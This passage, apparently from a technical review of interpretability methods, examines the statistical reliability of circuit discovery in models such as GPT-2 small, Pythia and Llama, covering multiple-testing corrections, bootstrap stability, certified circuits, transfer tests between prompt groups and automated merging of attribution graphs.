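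Adding cities barely helps. Even with millions of them, ten phrasings and a correlation of 0.1 can never give an effective size above 10 / 0.1 = 100. Spreading the same 2,000 prompts over more phrasings helps a great deal:

| Design | Correlation 0.02 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 phrasings × 200 prompts | 402 | 96 | 20 |
| 40 phrasings × 50 prompts | 1,010 | 339 | 78 |
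| 200 phrasings × 10 prompts | 1,695 | 1,053 | 364 |

The correlation varies by edge. A researcher who has saved each prompt's scores can estimate it, though only roughly from ten phrasings. It may well be higher than 0.1 for many edges, since models often use different circuits for different templates. Prompts about the same state also form groups, which further reduces the effective sample size.

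The effective sample size also depends on the claim. If the researcher claims only that an edge matters for these ten phrasings, differences between the phrasings add no sampling error, because the ten are the whole population. The figure of 96 applies to a claim about English phrasings in general, of which these ten are a small sample.

### Testing 32,491 edges at once

Under a common statistical test, an effect counts as real if its average is more than about two standard errors from zero. An edge with no effect passes this test 5 percent of the time. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so if none had any effect, about 1,625 would still pass.

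Methods that keep only the top edges have a form of the same problem. If all 32,491 averages were independent random noise, the largest would typically lie more than four standard errors from zero, which would look like strong evidence if seen alone. The scores of selected edges also tend to be too high, because an edge is more likely to be selected when random error raises its score. Measuring the selected edges again on held-out prompts removes this bias.

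*Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate for the PC Algorithm* (2016) calculates that 100 independent tests without a correction have a 99.4 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. Bonferroni's correction, the strictest common one, keeps that chance below 5 percent by dividing the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. For 32,491 edges, an average would then have to lie about 4.8 standard errors from zero. An edge with a CV of 2 typically gets that far with about 92 independent prompts, which is nearly the whole effective sample of the capitals battery, compared with 16 for a single uncorrected test.

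Researchers who can tolerate a few wrong edges can control the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of false positives among the edges they keep. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), which tests many kinds of edits to prompts, takes this approach because it is much less conservative. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, works as follows:

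1. For each edge, calculate the p-value, which is the probability of an average at least this far from zero if the edge had no effect.
2. Sort the edges from the smallest p-value to the largest.
3. Find the last edge in the list whose p-value is at most 5 percent × its position / 32,491.
4. Keep that edge and every edge before it.

If the procedure keeps 1,000 edges, the cut-off is a p-value of about 0.0015, a thousand times more lenient than Bonferroni's.

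The procedure's guarantee does not cover every kind of dependence between tests, and edges are far from independent. In EAP, for example, all edges into the same input share a gradient. A variant by Benjamini and Yekutieli works under any dependence, but for 32,491 tests it makes each cut-off about 11 times stricter. *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* (2026) applies this variant to the 6,320 possible connections between 80 biological neurons. Without correction, about 316 would pass a test at the 5% level by chance.

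Even a corrected test may not be the right one for choosing a circuit. Nearly every edge in a trained network probably has at least a small effect, and a big enough battery will detect it. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) reports a similar problem from screening connections using the weights alone, without any prompts. The screen covered 630 million possible connections in GPT-2 small and up to 130 billion in larger models. Between 70 and 89 percent of the pairs of attention heads were aligned much more or much less closely than chance would predict. A test that most candidates pass does little to narrow the choice, so it is more useful to test whether an edge's effect exceeds a minimum size that the researcher fixed in advance, such as 1 percent of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs.

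### What happened when researchers resampled the prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured how much whole circuits change from sample to sample. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, one of them trained to follow instructions. The tasks were the two already mentioned and subject-verb agreement. They found circuits with EAP-IG under three kinds of variation:

- **Bootstrap:** they drew prompts from the original data set with replacement to make 100 new data sets, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all.
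- **Fresh data:** they generated new data sets of the same kind.
- **Paraphrases:** they reworded the prompts.

They then compared the circuits in pairs. The average Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh data and 0.799 for paraphrases. The averages hide large differences between models and tasks:

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | Fresh data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
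| Two names | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two names | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Later year | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not run |
| Agreement | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | not run |
| Agreement | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | not run |

The Jaccard index penalizes differences heavily. Two circuits of equal size share 72 percent of their edges if their index is 0.561, and 88 percent if it is 0.79. Two random circuits of 300 edges in GPT-2 small would have an index of about 0.005. A single differing edge lowers the index more when the circuits are small. When the team varied the method's settings on the instruction-tuned Llama, the circuits had between 3 and 33 edges. If two circuits of seven edges each have one edge the other lacks, their index is 6/8 =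 0.75.

The team tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations in the table, only agreement in GPT-2 small passes. Its perfect score calls for some caution because the paper reports two results for it that can't both be exactly right: a KL divergence of zero between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, and different answers on 8 percent of prompts.

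The three averages also don't cover the same cases, because the team did not paraphrase the agreement prompts. On the five combinations that have all three results, the averages are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80. The difference in coverage matters more for the circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The published averages are 0.44 for the bootstrap, 0.30 for fresh data and 0.15 for paraphrases. On the same five combinations, they are 0.38, 0.16 and 0.15, so the gap between fresh data and paraphrases nearly disappears.

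It is harder to explain why the bootstrap gave so much less stable circuits than fresh data. Repeated prompts, the obvious explanation, may not be enough, because for a simple average, two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. A bootstrap sample typically contains only about 63 percent of the original prompts, and the repetition makes its averages as noisy as those from a fresh sample half the size. But two bootstrap samples also share many prompts, which makes their averages more alike and cancels the effect of the added noise.

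So the gap probably comes from another difference between the experiments, such as the size or make-up of the data sets. The circuit errors also suggest this. For the two-name task in Llama, the error was 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 with fresh data, a far larger difference than resampling alone should produce. The 0.561 figure is good evidence that circuits can change greatly, but the fresh-data figure is probably a better guide to what a second team would find with its own battery.

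The same check on the capitals battery should resample whole phrasings rather than individual prompts. If every resample contains about 200 prompts in each of the same ten phrasings, the circuits will look more stable than they would with new wording. Running more resamples doesn't correct this, because it makes the estimate of stability under the chosen scheme more precise without adding new phrasings.

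### Near-ties at the cut-off

Precise averages can still produce an unstable circuit because a small difference in score can decide whether the selection rule keeps an edge. Suppose the rule keeps the top 300 edges, and the edges ranked 300th and 301st have true average effects of 0.0100 and 0.0099. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5 and 1,000 independent prompts, each average has a standard error of about 0.00016. If the two edges' errors are independent, the sample will rank them in the wrong order about one time in three. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 13,500 independent prompts.

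With tens of thousands of edges, many are likely to have average scores close to any cut-off. After selection, the methods also remove any edges left in the circuit that no longer connect to anything, so losing one edge can remove others that scored well above the cut-off.

An unstable edge list may therefore have little effect on the circuit's performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues redrew the words for their copying task, the circuits differed even within a frequency band, but they were functionally interchangeable. A circuit found with common words also worked on rare ones. Depending on the model, their test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy advantage as small as 0.013 to 0.026 when a circuit was tested on its own band. A negative result like this requires a large sample, because a small one would miss even substantial differences.

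Méloux and colleagues saw signs of the same ambiguity in GPT-2 small, where the overlaps between bootstrap circuits sometimes fell into separate clusters. The model may contain several distinct circuits that all meet the selection criteria, or a few borderline edges may be included or excluded together. The team says it can't tell which from its data.

One way to avoid the problem of near-ties is to drop the cut-off. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, keeps a score for every edge and compares two sets of scores by their rank correlation. If the edges ranked 300 and 301 swap places, the correlation hardly changes. But rank correlation gives the order of unimportant edges as much weight as the order of important ones, and most of the more than 79,000 edges Sun counts in Gemma-2-2B are probably unimportant for any one task. A measure that weights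 edges by their effect would avoid both problems. Méloux and colleagues suggest that such a measure might reveal a stable core inside circuits that look unstable.

### Better scores and repeated selection

Some of the instability comes from errors in the gradient estimates, and better estimates should reduce it. Wu and colleagues tested this with CEAP, their conductance-based version of EAP. For each task, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts without replacement from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit from each sample, and compared the six pairs of circuits. They did this separately for each template and for a range of circuit sizes, on four models and three tasks.

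CEAP's circuits were at least as stable as EAP-IG's. The team also checked that CEAP wasn't choosing the same edges for every task, which would produce perfect overlap but useless circuits. So CEAP seems to remove some avoidable noise, but it can't remove real variation between prompts. Because the team analysed each template separately, the results don't show how stable a circuit would be across phrasings.

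Because selection is noisy, another approach is to repeat it. The researcher resamples the battery many times, selects a circuit each time, and records how often each edge appears. An edge that appears in 98 percent of the circuits has much stronger support than one that appears in 55 percent, though a single run might include both. This takes very little compute if the file contains an effect score for every prompt, because only the averaging and selection have to be repeated.

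Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the edges that most runs select. In their copying task, the edges common to most frequency bands were enough to recover at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest.

In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) prunes a single prompt's attribution graph repeatedly with different settings and sorts the edges into three groups: those selected every time, those selected at least half the time, and the rest, which are treated as noise. The frequencies therefore show robustness to settings rather than to prompts, but the same grouping would work for a resampled battery of prompts. The idea comes from stability selection, an older method that resamples the data and can limit false discoveries under certain assumptions. As Parekh notes, that guarantee does not carry over to a fixed list of settings.

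Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) report in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* how often edge scores changed sign across ten bootstrap samples. For the two-name task in GPT-2 small, 9.1 percent of edges changed sign at least once, compared with 6.5 percent for multiple-choice questions in a small Qwen model. The shared-task team's sign filter removed edges whose confidence interval came too close to zero.

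But their interval is too narrow. The spread of an average across bootstrap samples is already an estimate of its standard error, and the team divides it again by the square root of the number of bootstrap samples. With ten bootstrap samples, the interval is about a third of the correct width, and with 1,000 it would be about a thirtieth of the correct width, even though the data would be the same.

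Filtering improved all six validation results on a measure of how well the circuit performs the task, but in four of the six it made the circuit match the full model's behaviour less closely. For the two-name task in Qwen, the distance from the full model rose from 0.025 to 0.285. An edge whose average effect is uncertain may still affect the output on many prompts, so removing it can worsen the match.

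### Certified circuits

Inclusion frequencies can also support a formal guarantee. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, give one for limited changes to the data set. Their method wraps around any existing way of finding circuits:

1. Make 1,000 smaller data sets by deleting each prompt at random with a fixed probability, for example 95 percent.
2. Find a circuit from each one.
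3. Include an edge if it is almost certain to appear in more than a set share of such circuits, for example 90 percent. Exclude it if it is almost certain to be missing from more than 90 percent.
4. Leave all other edges undecided, and out of the circuit.

The "almost certain" in step 3 allows for the limited number of random data sets, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of edges.

The guarantee follows from a short argument. Suppose someone replaces r prompts in the original data set. This makes no difference to a smaller data set from which all r are missing. With a deletion probability of d, that happens with probability d^r. The edge's frequency can therefore fall by at most 1 − d^r. If it started above 90 percent, it stays above 50 percent as long as

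d^r ≥ 0.6

For d = 0.95, this holds for up to nine replacements, since 0.95⁹ is 0.63 and 0.95¹⁰ is just under 0.6. It also holds for additions and removals. The edge would still appear in most of the circuits, but it might not reach 90 percent again.

Anani and colleagues tested the method mainly on image models, and also on GPT-2 small with EAP-IG. They used 100 prompts per task to find circuits for three tasks: the two-name task, a harder version of it, and a task about years. On new prompts of the same kind, the certified circuits matched the full accuracy of ordinary ones with 58, 38 and 75 percent fewer edges. On the harder two-name task with added distractions, accuracy rose from 85 to 91 percent. The team chose the deletion probability and the required share separately for each task to get the best result, so these gains may be somewhat overstated.

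On one of the image models, repeating the selection 1,000 times took about 1,000 times as long as finding a single circuit, but saving the scores for each image reduced this to 2.4 times. On the image models, certification did clearly better than a simple majority vote over the same 1,000 circuits, so the high threshold seems to add something beyond averaging.

The method has to delete more of the data to tolerate more changes. For the harder two-name task and the one about years, the team deleted each prompt with 99 percent probability, which allows for 42 to 59 changes, depending on the threshold. With 100 prompts, this leaves an average of one per data set, and more than a third of the data sets would be empty. The results must then depend partly on how the software treats an empty data set. Starting with 2,000 prompts would avoid this by leaving about 20 in each data set.

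The certificate also covers only the stability of the selection, so an edge with no real effect will be certified if a gradient method consistently gives it a high score. And the number of prompt changes it allows is small compared with the uncertainty about phrasing. Replacing one of the ten phrasings in the capitals battery changes 200 prompts. For the certificate to cover that many changes with a 90 percent threshold, the method would have to find each circuit from about five prompts.

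## When one average hides several mechanisms

Suppose the model finds a city's state by one route when the city comes early in the prompt and by another when the city comes last. A battery with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt could give the scores below, which are invented. A positive score means the edge supports the right answer.

| Edge | City early | City last | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
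| On route A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| On route B | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Opposite effects | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Weaker but always used | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Route A has the highest score on one half of the prompts and route B on the other, but averaging makes them look like parts of one circuit that both contribute modestly on every prompt. A rule that keeps edges with an average score above 1.1 would drop both routes and keep only the last edge. The third edge's opposite effects cancel out in the average.

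A wide spread in an edge's scores can suggest that the average hides more than one mechanism. The edge on route A scores either 2 or 0, so its standard deviation is as large as its mean, but noisy scores on a single route could produce the same spread. Two routes produce a more specific pattern, in which all the edges on route A score highly on the same prompts and the edges on route B score near zero on those prompts. A researcher who doesn't know the groups in advance has to compare whole circuits across prompts to find this pattern.

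### Grouping prompts by circuit

Franco and colleagues used a procedure that would work for most batteries:

1. Find a separate circuit for each prompt and write it down as a set of parts.
2. Calculate the Jaccard distance between every two circuits, which is 1 minus their Jaccard index. For 2,000 prompts, this means 1,999,000 pairs.
3. Start with every prompt in its own group and keep merging the two closest groups. The distance between two groups is the average over all pairs with one prompt in each.
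4. Choose a representative circuit for each group, the one with the smallest total distance to the others.

For example, take four prompts whose circuits have four edges each. The first two circuits share three edges, and so do the last two, but each circuit in one pair shares only one edge with each circuit in the other. Within a pair, the index is 3/5, so the distance is 0.4. Across pairs, the index is 1/7 and the distance is 0.86. The procedure merges the circuits within each pair at 0.4 and merges the two pairs only at 0.86. This gap suggests two groups.

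A representative is a circuit the method found on an actual prompt, whereas the edges with the highest average scores in a group might never occur together on any prompt.

The procedure will group prompts even if their circuits differ only by chance, so the groups need a check against something known independently, such as the prompts' phrasing. Differences in circuit size can also create apparent groups. In Gemma-2-2B, the average circuit had 140 parts for one of Franco and colleagues' wordings and 647 for another. Two circuits of those sizes can't have an index above 0.22, even if the larger contains all of the smaller.

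The groups also depend on what counts as a part. Franco and colleagues trace each circuit backwards from the components that directly raise the logit of the right answer. For each attention head they reach, they look for a small set of signals that made it attend where it did. A signal is what one earlier component contributes along one of the directions the head uses to match tokens. They remove signals until the attention weight falls below 2.5 times an even share, then move on to the components that wrote those signals.

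The study compared three definitions of a part in GPT-2 small: 156 heads and MLP blocks, 10,296 edges into heads, or 658,944 combinations of an edge and a direction. The groups were clearest with the third definition. Across prompts, the model often used the same heads but connected them differently or sent different signals between them.

### Name order and wording

Franco and colleagues applied this to their 3,000 sentences with two names. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split mainly by whether the person who receives the object is named first or second in the opening clause. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In Gemma-2-2B, they didn't group cleanly by either property.

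The differences in average distance are smaller than this description suggests. Franco and colleagues report the average distance within each group relative to the average over all prompts. Assuming that the groups are equal in size, these figures imply how much further apart two circuits are when their prompts differ in name order or wording than when they match:

| Model | Different name order | Different wording |
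|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 7% |
| Pythia-160M | 3% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 3% |

By this measure, wording matters about as much as name order in GPT-2 small. Percentages like these can understate a difference when most distances are close to 1. For example, a fall in distance from 0.90 to 0.86 is only about 4 percent, but it raises the overlap from 0.10 to 0.14. Still, a researcher who knows a prompt's name order can predict little about which exact parts its circuit will contain.

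The better evidence for two mechanisms in GPT-2 small comes from the signals. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the right answer is "Kelly", the second name. Four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that an automatic labelling method described as the second item in a pair. Another head writes a matching signal at the final "to", and a later head attends to "Kelly" and copies it to the output. When the right answer is the first name, the second-item signal would pick out the wrong person, and the representative circuit relies instead on more general signals about parallel structure. The same head copies the name in both cases, but the signals it receives point in roughly opposite directions.

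A map of heads would therefore show the same copying head in both circuits but not the difference between them. Conversely, in Pythia-160M, the wordings "working at the" and "commuting to the" had distinct groups of circuits, but the groups' representatives mostly used the same heads with the same signals, applied to different words, so prompts in different groups don't necessarily use different mechanisms.

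### Near-zero overlap between sentence structures

Wu and colleagues found a much sharper split. They scored edges separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, then chose a circuit size at which the circuits reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour fairly well on average. The prompts fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups.

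They also report template-dependent circuits in Pythia-160M and on the two-name task. But for the two-name task in GPT-2 small, even circuits of 6,000 edges, nearly a fifth of the model's total, missed the target they had set for reproducing the behaviour, so differences between those circuits are harder to interpret.

The position of the noun that determines the verb could explain the two groups of agreement prompts. In some prompts, such as "The teachers the parent", that noun is the last word, so its number is already available at the position where the model makes its prediction. In others, such as "The senators like to watch television shows and", attention heads have to move that information from an earlier position. If this explains the split, the two groups do use different mechanisms, but for a simple reason that a researcher could have predicted.

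Wu and colleagues argue more broadly that finding a comprehensive circuit for a task "may be an unattainable goal", because a task can be phrased in endlessly many ways. They add that changing a model's behaviour through a known circuit may fail on untested phrasings. The second point seems right, but the first does not follow from the number of possible phrasings. Their agreement set has 15 sentence frames and produced two main groups. If new frames mostly joined existing groups, a handful of circuits could cover the task. A researcher could check this by adding frames in batches and counting the new groups that appear with each batch.

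Wu and colleagues also tested weight-sparse transformers, which are trained with most of their weights at zero and so have smaller circuits. They hoped this training might force a model to use one circuit for every template. They compared sparse and ordinary models on two Python tasks: closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and continuing correctly after "else" or "elif".

Weight sparsity didn't make circuits from different templates overlap much more. In the best-matched pair of models, their average overlap on the quotation-mark task was 0.31 in the sparse model and 0.37 in the ordinary one. On the other task, it was 0.39 in both. Overlap on that second task rose from 0.36 to 0.45 as the number of nonzero weights fell. But overlap between circuits for different tasks rose by a comparable amount, so the sparser models may have had fewer parts to choose from.

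### A test for different mechanisms

Overlap compares only what the circuits contain, so a researcher who wants to compare what they do can run each circuit on the other group's prompts. The invented example below has two groups of prompts and one circuit from each. In both cases, the circuits have an overlap of only 0.1, and guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

| | Case 1: group A prompts | Case 1: group B prompts | Case 2: group A prompts | Case 2: group B prompts |
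|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit from group A | 95% | 52% | 94% | 92% |
| Circuit from group B | 50% | 93% | 93% | 95% |

In case 1, each circuit works only on its own group, which is what different mechanisms would produce. In case 2, both circuits work on both groups, so they are probably two descriptions of one mechanism. The comparison can be reduced to one number:

own-group advantage = ½ × [(A's accuracy − B's accuracy on group A) + (B's accuracy − A's accuracy on group B)]

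This comes to 43 points in case 1 and 2 points in case 2. Each subtraction compares two circuits on the same prompts, so it doesn't matter if one group is harder. Comparing one circuit's accuracy on the two groups would mix the circuit's limits with the difficulty of the prompts.

Bayat Makou and colleagues publish a table of this kind for Pythia-160M. It compares their usual copying task, in which ten unrelated words separate the two copies of the sequence, with a version without those words:

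| | Without unrelated words | With unrelated words |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit found without them | 82.7% | 80.4% |
| Circuit found with them | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Full model | 88.4% | 98.7% |

The circuit found with unrelated words does better on both versions. It is more complete than the other circuit, although their overlap is only 0.54. The own-group advantage is ½ × [(82.7 − 88.9) + (92.4 − 80.4)] = 2.9 points. A researcher who looked only at the second column would see a 12-point gap and might conclude that the longer task needs its own mechanism.

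For this test, both circuits should be about the same size and much smaller than the model, because a large enough circuit, such as the full model, will work on any group. The prompts must be new, and the researcher has to group them by a property such as sentence structure, because grouping them by their own circuits would make the test circular. It also helps to find a second circuit from fresh prompts in the same group. If that circuit does as badly as the one from the other group, the problem lies in how the circuits were found.

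### The same mechanism for rare and common words

Bayat Makou and colleagues used the transfer test to check whether word frequency changes how a model copies. With ACDC, they found 75 circuits, one for each combination of five Pythia models (70 million to 1.4 billion parameters), five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control), and three draws of words.

The circuits did differ by word frequency. In every model, two circuits from the same frequency band overlapped more than two from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032. These differences are reliable but small compared with the variation within a band. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Most of the apparent difference between rare and common words would also appear if the team drew new words from the same band.

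Circuits transferred across bands, but unevenly. In the largest model, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92 percent on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands scored only 72 percent on rarer words. The team's explanation is that the circuits for rarer words were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. Without that explanation, the lower score could be mistaken for evidence of a separate mechanism. The explanation fits their results on subject-verb agreement, where circuits for rarer words were not consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models.

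They also measured how much accuracy each circuit gains from edges beyond those that all five conditions share. In the largest model, these additional edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the circuit's own band and 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97 percent (the second figure divided by the first). The smallest of the five models had the lowest efficiency, 81 percent. The paper describes the additional edges as specific to one band, but the gains match the whole gap between the shared edges and the full circuit, so the additional edges seem to include edges that some of the other bands also use.

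The edges shared by all five conditions were a poor summary of the mechanism. They kept 71 percent of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 percent in the largest. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the accuracy in every model except the smallest. A strict intersection drops any edge that one search happens to miss, even if that edge is useful in every condition.

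The circuits had a small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band, close to the smallest advantage the test could reliably detect (1.3 to 2.6 points). The team thinks the advantage comes from using corrupted values for edges outside the circuit, because it disappeared when they set those edges to zero instead. But that change also reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, which left little room for an advantage. Any specialisation by word frequency probably adds at most about 3 points in this task.

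In another test, which didn't depend on circuits, they copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output then followed the first prompt at least 94 percent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. But the swap worked best in late layers, where the stream may already contain the answer, so the test gives good evidence that the models store the answer in the same form across bands, but weaker evidence that they find it in the same way.

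### A control with two known mechanisms

A test that never finds a difference would produce the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a case that they knew had two mechanisms. They trained ten small transformers on prompts that began with one of two cue words. After one cue, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

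Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, disabling the attention heads in the last three layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLP blocks did the opposite. The team then applied their usual procedure to those six models:

| | Same rule | Different rules |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy when one circuit is run on the other's prompts | 99.9% | 57.7% |

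The team scored each answer against the one the other rule would give, so guessing would give about 50 percent. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other at all; their transfer efficiency was about −6 percent.

This control shows that the procedure can detect a complete separation between heads and MLP blocks. It doesn't show whether the procedure would detect subtler divisions that pretrained models may contain, such as two routes that share most of their heads, or one that accounts for 80 percent of the computation on some prompts and 40 percent on others. The circuits also don't distinguish token positions, so two groups that used the same edges at different positions would look alike. That matters little for word frequency, where every prompt has the same layout, but it could matter a lot for name order.

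### Many circuits for the same prompts

The same prompts can yield different circuits. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 small for a circuit for the two-name task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing edges from the first. They set everything outside each circuit to zero. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and were both 100 percent accurate, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. (Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 46.) On grammar and coding tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5 to 11 percent and were 91 to 100 percent accurate.

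The penalty was not the main cause. Without it, 20 searches from different random starting points gave circuits of 987 edges on average, and only 20 edges appeared in every circuit. But this is a strict test, because an edge that each search had an 80 percent chance of including would appear in all 20 circuits only about 1 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model contains many equally valid mechanisms for one task, and they support this with a mathematical argument. If each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the answer, many different sets of edges will add up to nearly the same total. There are about 848 million ways to choose 10 edges from just 40. Small differences between the totals won't change the model's answer as long as the right answer leads by a comfortable margin.

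Their results suggest that the circuits have more in common than the 4.1 percent implies. Removing the first circuit from the model leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46 percent, about chance. Either the 96 shared edges are crucial, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive. Some evidence supports the first possibility. When the team added the penalty to the 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone gave more than 90 percent accuracy.

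The team reduced these 11 to a chain of three edges, from the input through the first MLP block and one late attention head to the output. This chain was 86.7 percent accurate. Wang and colleagues had found that this head lowers the logits of the names it attends to. With the edges that direct its attention set to zero, the head probably attends to all positions about equally, so it would lower the repeated name's logit twice and the other name's once. If so, the chain picks the right name by counting how often each name appears. The full model may do little of this counting, since Wang and colleagues' circuit works mainly by directing attention.

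Combining prompts can also make a part look essential, as it did with the three edges. When Chen and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52 percent. When they prohibited the edges from the start, they could no longer find a circuit for the whole task with more than 80 percent accuracy. But when they searched each name order separately, they found accurate circuits without the edges, and they conclude that the edges are not essential. Within one name order, however, the right answer is always in the same position, so a circuit could score perfectly by choosing that position without detecting which name is repeated. Running each circuit on the other name order would show whether it does this.

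The number of acceptable circuits also depends on how much of the model's output they have to reproduce. Using another search method, Chen and colleagues found that the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by only 6 percent when the circuits just had to choose the right name, but by 34 percent when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Some of the variety therefore arises because the test requires only one two-way choice, which many parts of a model can produce.

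Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three explanations for such variety: the search is unstable, several small subgraphs can reproduce the same behaviour, or the model runs several independent pathways. They find direct evidence for the first two and say that their results are compatible with the third. Chen and colleagues' results also seem compatible with the third.

### Which differences have passed the test

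Franco and colleagues did not run a transfer test on their groups. For name order in GPT-2 small, the opposing signals into the copying head are good evidence of a real difference, but they come from comparing just two representative circuits. For wording in Pythia-160M, the evidence leans towards one mechanism with many descriptions. The overlap figures that Méloux and colleagues report for paraphrases also compare only structure.

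Wu and colleagues swapped the circuits of a single pair of agreement prompts, the two quoted earlier about senators and teachers. These circuits had an overlap of 0.13. The figures below give the probability of the right verb form minus that of the wrong one:

| | Senators prompt | Teachers prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Its own circuit | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| The other prompt's circuit | 0.26 | −0.22 |

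The teachers circuit largely works on the senators prompt, but the senators circuit fails on the teachers prompt, where it gives a negative value. Wu and colleagues interpret this value as a reversal of the intended effect. However, a circuit that did nothing would also give a negative value, because the edges outside the circuit keep their values from the corrupted prompt, which should favour the wrong verb. The comparison omits the value for the corrupted prompt, which would show whether the circuit reversed the effect or did nothing. The near-zero overlap across hundreds of prompts makes two mechanisms plausible, but one pair that transfers in only one direction is weak evidence for them.

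In the broadest test on pretrained models, Rai and colleagues compared circuits for variants of a task and found that each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 comparisons. This functional evidence suggests that changes in syntax, complexity or subject matter often change the mechanism. But the other 93 comparisons include any in which only one of the two circuits failed, which could also happen if a circuit was incomplete.

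So far, only the difference that Bayat Makou and colleagues built into their small transformers has clearly passed. Word frequency was tested most thoroughly and made almost no functional difference. Changing the words in a fixed sentence frame seems to leave the mechanism intact, but changing the sentence's structure may change it.

GPT-2 small's two name orders would be a good case to test next, since four runs on new prompts would fill the table. The circuits would have to match the model's full output probabilities, not just choose the right name. Otherwise, each circuit could learn to pick the name in a fixed position, and it would then fail on the other order even if the model handled both orders in the same way.

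## Grouping and describing thousands of graphs automatically

Reading an attribution graph means sorting its nodes into supernodes, working out what each one does and following the edges between them. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites an estimate that this takes an experienced person about two hours. At that rate, 2,000 graphs would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. Computing the graphs is quick by comparison. *ADAG*, which uses neurons instead of transcoder features, traced 10,000 addition prompts in about six hours on four GPUs.

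Software can help with labelling and merging graphs. Labelling groups and describes the nodes of one graph. Merging sorts the nodes of many graphs into one shared set of groups, so that a researcher can count how often each group appears. Labelling alone saves most of the reading time but leaves 2,000 separate descriptions. If one graph has a group called "Texas" and another has one called "southern states", somebody still has to decide whether they are the same thing.

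### How ADAG merges graphs

ADAG does both jobs. Arora and colleagues built it on their method for tracing neurons, and it starts from the neurons that the method keeps on each prompt. For each neuron on each prompt, it computes an attribution profile, which consists of two lists of numbers:

- input attribution, one number per token: the token's vector · the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to that vector
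- output contribution, one number per candidate next token: the neuron's activation × the gradient of that token's logit with respect to the activation

The first list shows which words activated the neuron, and the second shows which answers it supported or opposed. The usual labels, based on the texts where a neuron is active and the tokens it promotes, can miss influences from further away. In a random sample of neurons from Llama 3.1 8B, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers.

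The next step is to measure how similar two neurons are. Suppose three neurons have these profiles on the Dallas prompt (the figures are invented):

| Neuron | Input: "state" | Input: "Dallas" | Output: "Austin" | Output: "Texas" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | −3 | 4 |

ADAG compares the two lists separately using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. For A and B, the input similarity is 20/25 = 0.8 and the output similarity is 15/25 = 0.6. ADAG sets any negative similarity to zero and takes the harmonic mean of the two:

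similarity on one prompt = 2 × input similarity × output similarity / (input similarity + output similarity)

This gives 0.96/1.4 = 0.69 for A and B. Neurons B and C respond to exactly the same input, but their output similarity is −0.6, so their harmonic mean is 0, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.2. The harmonic mean keeps neurons with opposite effects apart, because those effects would partly cancel if a researcher suppressed the neurons together.

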